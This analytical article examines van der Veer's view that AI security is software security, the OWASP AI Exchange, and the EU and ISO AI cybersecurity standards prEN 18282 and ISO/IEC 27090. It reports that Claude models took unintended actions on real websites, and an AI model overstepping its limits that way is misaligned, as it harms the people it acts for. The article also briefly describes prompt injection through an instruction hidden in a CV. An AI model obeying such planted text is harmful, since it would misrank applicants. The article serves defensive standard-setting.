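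A small change to an AI model can invalidate earlier test results. In a well-structured program, a programmer who changes the address form can be fairly confident that payments still work. But retraining the fraud model on one more month of data may alter parameters that it uses for every payment, and the model can get worse at recognising an old type of fraud. If a supplier updates a hosted model, the customer's test results describe a model that is no longer in use. Continuous validation can reveal that a model has got worse, but only after the change and only in behaviour that somebody measures.

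Van der Veer responds by putting the protection outside the model. In the keynote he also applied the zero-trust principle behind blast radius control to models that make wrong decisions without being attacked. The idea that AI is software is most useful here, because permissions, approval steps and logs are ordinary software that programmers know how to test.

This works well for an e-mail assistant with a restricted mail tool, but less well for a system whose whole purpose is to use the model's judgement. For example, no permission check can establish whether an aircraft is civilian. A person could check, but van der Veer himself warned that programmers who only review AI's code, like drivers who only watch a self-driving car, get tired and lose their skills. That leaves his advice not to use AI for some tasks, which is sensible but much more drastic than "Keep calm, AI is just software".

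Van der Veer wants AI engineers to learn about security and work with the existing security staff, rather than have a separate security discipline for AI. He accepts that training a model to resist manipulated input, or finding poisoned samples among millions, takes mathematics that few security professionals know. He said a security specialist who tries to learn everything risks becoming "a jack of all trades and master of none".

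His division of labour is reasonable for most companies, which buy their models and mainly have to secure the systems around them. Recupito et al. note that learning modules make up only a small fraction of the code in systems that use them, which is another reason to keep AI within the normal software organisation. But a small part of the code can account for most of the risk, and better defences against poisoning or prompt injection will have to come from specialised research. The argument that AI is software is therefore stronger as advice on who should be responsible for AI security than on which methods will work.

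### Catastrophic risk, safety and security

Van der Veer opened the keynote by saying that without security people AI would be "mankind's doom". He did not describe how this would happen. He said people can argue about what AI may be able to do by itself, but hacking AI to do harm is a threat "for sure".

The missile was his most extreme example. When he presented it at a military conference in The Hague, people told him they did not want to give autonomy to AI. Someone in the audience asked what would happen if the enemy did, and nobody answered. Van der Veer himself wanted his children's book to end with the message that people must stay in control of AI.

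The keynote also included a diagram of how security relates to other concerns about AI, which the AI Exchange explains in more detail. In the diagram, a model can produce wrong output because someone has attacked it or because it meets input unlike its training data, and either way the output can harm people. Safety and security therefore deal with the same harm and share many of the controls that limit it, such as human oversight, but safety has to deal with accidents as well as attackers. Van der Veer advised security specialists to master the attacks first and then help colleagues with the other problems, because they are good at imagining what can go wrong.

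This order of priorities can miss unintended actions that involve no attacker, such as those Anthropic reported in October 2026, when it said its Claude models had taken such actions on real websites. A threat analysis that starts from an attacker's way in will not find such a case, and a filter for hostile input has nothing to detect. Restricting permissions would still help, and van der Veer also recommends it for models that have not been attacked. But a team that thinks only about attackers may give too much freedom to a trusted internal agent that no outsider can reach.

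## From the AI Exchange to international and European security standards

Van der Veer and his co-authors at the AI Exchange believe that people who want to secure an AI system struggle to find and understand the right guidance. OWASP AI Exchange describes existing standards and guidelines as complex, inconsistent, fragmented, incomplete and sometimes outdated, and attributes this to a general lack of expertise in AI security. The proposed remedy is to keep one open text up to date, give its content to formal standards committees through official liaisons, and link it to other guidance through OpenCRE.

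One more guide could easily add to the fragmentation. The plan works only if other publishers adopt the AI Exchange's terms or at least link to them.

### OpenCRE and the SANS guidelines

OpenCRE is a catalogue of requirements that many security standards share, such as checking a user's identity. Each requirement has one entry, which links to the sections that deal with it in different standards. A developer reading a section of one standard can follow its link to the entry and find the equivalent sections in others. Comparing ten standards directly with one another would take 45 comparisons, while a shared catalogue needs only ten sets of links. People can also ask questions through a chatbot, OpenCRE-Chat.

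A link shows that two passages cover the same subject, but what they require may differ. If one standard requires encryption of training data and another only recommends it, a company that must follow both standards still has to read each one.

In version 1.3 of the SANS guidelines, Abugharbia and colleagues sort controls into eight categories that follow the AI Exchange's summary of essentials. They merge access control and data protection into "conventional security controls", but they have a separate category for keeping data away from the model because of zero model trust. Most topics end with links to the matching AI Exchange pages, which explain the threats behind the advice.

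Some of the same people work on both texts, so this agreement does not independently confirm that the AI Exchange is right. The guidelines' 24 contributing authors include van der Veer and Chris Cochran of SANS, who leads the AI Exchange's work on agents. Readers who use both guides will at least find the same terms in them.

### Article 15(5) and the harmonised standards

Nobody has to follow OWASP or SANS, but the AI Act is law. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, output or performance. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in regulated products. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five problems:

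- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err (evasion)
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The article does not specify how good these measures have to be. EU lawmakers usually leave such details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies write it, and the Commission then checks it against the law. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, complies with the law if it follows the standard. The Commission notes in its request for the AI Act standards that this presumption extends only to the legal requirements the standard covers. A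 provider may comply in another way but then has to demonstrate its compliance itself.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its Working Group 5 writes the cybersecurity standard. National standards bodies from 34 countries can vote on drafts, and liaison organisations can comment. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21.

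According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the EU member states, presumably through their national standards bodies, elected van der Veer as co-editor. An editor maintains the draft, puts the group's decisions into words and helps work through comments. As with ISO/IEC 5338, van der Veer can influence the wording but cannot decide the contents.

### What prEN 18282 asks for

Work on the standard began on 2 October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. The draft went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), subtitled "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". The standard is for high-risk systems, though providers of other systems can use it too.

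The chapters follow the order in which a provider would work. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. It first determines the circumstances, including the system's assets and the conditions in which customers use it. Then it looks for vulnerabilities specific to AI, such as the model's learning from past hiring decisions that customers upload. Next, it identifies threats, such as a customer's employee uploading false decisions to poison the data. The company decides whether the risk is relevant and acceptable, chooses measures, tests them and documents each step.

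The chapter on measures has a part for each of the five problems in Article 15(5), with the law's five verbs as headings. The company could prevent poisoning by restricting who may upload decisions, and detect it by looking for unusual batches. It could respond by withdrawing the affected model, and resolve the problem by deleting the false records and retraining. "Control" here means a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack, which is narrower than its meaning in the AI Exchange. For example, a recruiter could also read a sample of the rejected applications. The AI Exchange would call this blast radius control.

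The chapter on testing covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It has headings on what the attacker knows and on the criteria for passing. Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", presumably refers to events, such as retraining, that require the provider to test again.

The draft gives generative AI little space. The section on it starts on page 35, has none of the five headings, and ends before the next chapter starts on page 36, while evasion gets about three pages. The definitions do include direct and indirect prompt injection. If the ranking software uses a language model and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, the company may get more help from the section on evasion, because the draft defines evasion broadly enough to include this attack.

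The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves out conventional security, which "remains applicable" under other standards. It therefore does not cover a thief who logs in with a stolen password and copies the training data. The omission keeps the text short and avoids duplication, but a provider who treated the draft as a complete list of controls would miss the conventional ones that the AI Exchange includes.

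His view that AI is software appears in an annex, which recommends that providers set up an AI management system, apply good software engineering practice to AI development, and include AI in their information security management. The annex is "informative", so a provider can ignore it and still conform to the standard. This may be because, under the Commission's criteria, harmonised standards should set requirements for the product and not for the company's competence or resources.

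### The enquiry and the new deadlines

The public enquiry closed in mid-July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have published the result. The European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI and describes the rest as still in development.

The published standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The enquiry for EN 18286 had ended on 22 January, so the remaining steps took about nine months. At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite prEN 18282 around April 2027. In June 2026, the catalogue entry for prEN 18282, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but the Commission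 has to approve the text after that.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry is positive, which could save some time. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC calls this "exceptional and temporary" and stresses that all stakeholders can still take part in the enquiry. It is unclear whether prEN 18282 will skip the vote, because the Lithuanian standards body's record of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists one as a later stage. If it skips the vote, the comments from the summer of 2026, including any from AI Exchange contributors, will affect only the second edition.

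The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. Partly because of this delay, Parliament and the Council postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091

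The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). An ISO/IEC subcommittee began work on it in 2022 and published it on 14 October 2026. It offers guidance to organisations of any size that develop or use AI, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity with EU law.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, according to a commentary on the specialist website ISO27001security. Each threat gets about a page on what it is, what damage it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps attacks to assets and to life cycle stages, for which the standard draws on ISO/IEC 5338.

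The EU could not adopt the international text without checking whether it fits the AI Act. The Commission had already rejected another international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. Van der Veer and the AI Exchange also contribute to ISO/IEC 27091, which covers privacy in AI systems.

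### How much of the AI Exchange is in the standards

The OWASP AI Exchange reports that it contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. The bibliography of prEN 18282 begins on page 55, so the contribution was longer than the body of the draft. The working group must have condensed or dropped much of it.

On a February 2024 slide, van der Veer wrote that JTC 21 had adopted content from the AI Exchange "verbatim". Formal work on prEN 18282 started eight months later, so he was probably referring to earlier working papers. The same words may or may not be in the 2026 draft.

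A comparison of the three texts gives mixed evidence:

| | AI Exchange | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Free practical guidance | Requirements that support Article 15(5) | International guidance |
| Order | Threats by place and goal, with controls for each | Circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests | Types of compromise, then mitigations |
| Conventional security | Included | Excluded | A clause on applying information security and an annex on AI versions of conventional attacks |

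The most visible feature of prEN 18282, its five problems and five kinds of measure, comes from the AI Act, so it isn't evidence of the AI Exchange's influence. Every source named in the definitions is an EU law or an ISO standard. prEN 18282 takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so the AI Exchange may have influenced them indirectly. Its definition of data poisoning also covers poisoning of data that a system retrieves while running, which the AI Exchange treats as a separate threat.

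The annex of recommendations is the closest match. Its three headings correspond to the governance controls on van der Veer's 2024 slides, which cover AI risk management, information security management and AI software engineering. The annex in ISO/IEC 27090 that maps attacks to assets and life-cycle stages also resembles a table on those slides. But these are fairly natural ways to organise the subject, and the ISO project began in the same year as the OWASP guide, so each could have influenced the other.

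The AI Exchange's licence does not require a committee to credit it, so the missing credits prove little. CEN-CENELEC's rules also restrict working documents to participating bodies. The AI Exchange very probably influenced both texts, but an outsider cannot establish how much of its wording remains.

### Speed, scope and price

ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from shortly before the standard's publication, compares ISO's procedure to a "sausage machine" that takes three years or more to produce a standard. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in the year ChatGPT appeared, and attacks on AI systems have changed greatly since then. The post acknowledges that such a fast-moving field is hard to standardise, and adds that ISO improves its standards over time.

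Van der Veer's approach partly addresses this complaint, because the AI Exchange can describe a new attack within days while the standards provide stable terms and duties. The danger is that a provider will do only what the standard requires. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, following it brings the legal advantage even if the AI Exchange has since added better advice.

The same critic objects that ISO/IEC 27090 deals mainly with deliberate attacks and largely neglects accidents, insiders, and harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system. The AI Exchange is deliberately limited in a similar way. The introduction to prEN 18282 mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, yet a note to the definition of cybersecurity risk refers to "harm to an organization". If someone manipulates the ranking software, the rejected applicants may suffer more than the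 company. A provider that assessed only its own losses could accept a risk that the AI Act expects it to reduce.

Price is a more awkward problem for someone who promotes open knowledge. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft, costs at least 149.80 euros. Readers can see the contents list, introduction and many definitions for free, but not the requirements. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once the Official Journal has cited them.

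The AI Exchange plans to bring its research for the European standard back into its free guide, in a project that van der Veer leads. CEN-CENELEC lets contributors reuse their own material as long as this does not harm the "exploitation of the common work". As the free guide becomes more useful, it competes more with the standard that CEN-CENELEC's members sell.

### Discretion or checklists

Two endorsements on the AI Exchange's website show what companies want from a standard. Dimitri van Zantvliet of Dutch Railways praises an approach that does not burden engineers with "irrelevant checklists". Sri Manda of the fitness company Peloton wants standards that are "really clear" but also allow "flexible compliance". Clarity and flexibility conflict, because exceptions that make a rule flexible also make it harder to tell whether a company has complied.

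The introduction to prEN 18282 sets out a principle that makes the standard flexible. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure, provided it justifies this in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because a method for finding poisoned images may be useless for a model that processes text, and nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection.

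But a provider has an incentive to conclude that the expensive technique is unattainable, and for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. Regulators can check the written justification, but often only after the system is on the market. In its criteria, the Commission asks for standards that "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and for reproducible tests. When it reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025, it found that one of the main issues was how detailed the technical requirements should be. Whether prEN 18282 has solved this depends mostly on how strict its acceptance criteria for tests are.

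### Whose consensus?

The OWASP AI Exchange's claim to represent "the consensus on AI security and privacy" is too strong, because the project selects its own authors and companies that disagree with it can stay away. A formal standard has a better claim to consensus, since national bodies vote on it.

The formal process also has critics. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants the committees to publish their minutes, experts' affiliations and the clients of participating consultants. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

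The Commission replied that writing technical standards takes industry expertise, and that consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses are represented in JTC 21. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, so the survey may understate industry's share. Outsiders can comment during the enquiry, and Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* on prEN 18282 was free, but the working group had already made most of the choices by then.

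The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

On this point the AI Exchange does better than JTC 21, because it names many of its contributors and makes changes to its text public. Van der Veer's case also supports the demand for disclosure. Besides its interest in the EXIN exam, SIG sells assessments of software quality, and the draft's annex recommends improving software quality. Nothing in the public part of the draft favours SIG's products, and the annex is voluntary. But outsiders can weigh his interests only because he and his employer advertise his role, and they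 cannot do the same for most of the standard's other writers.
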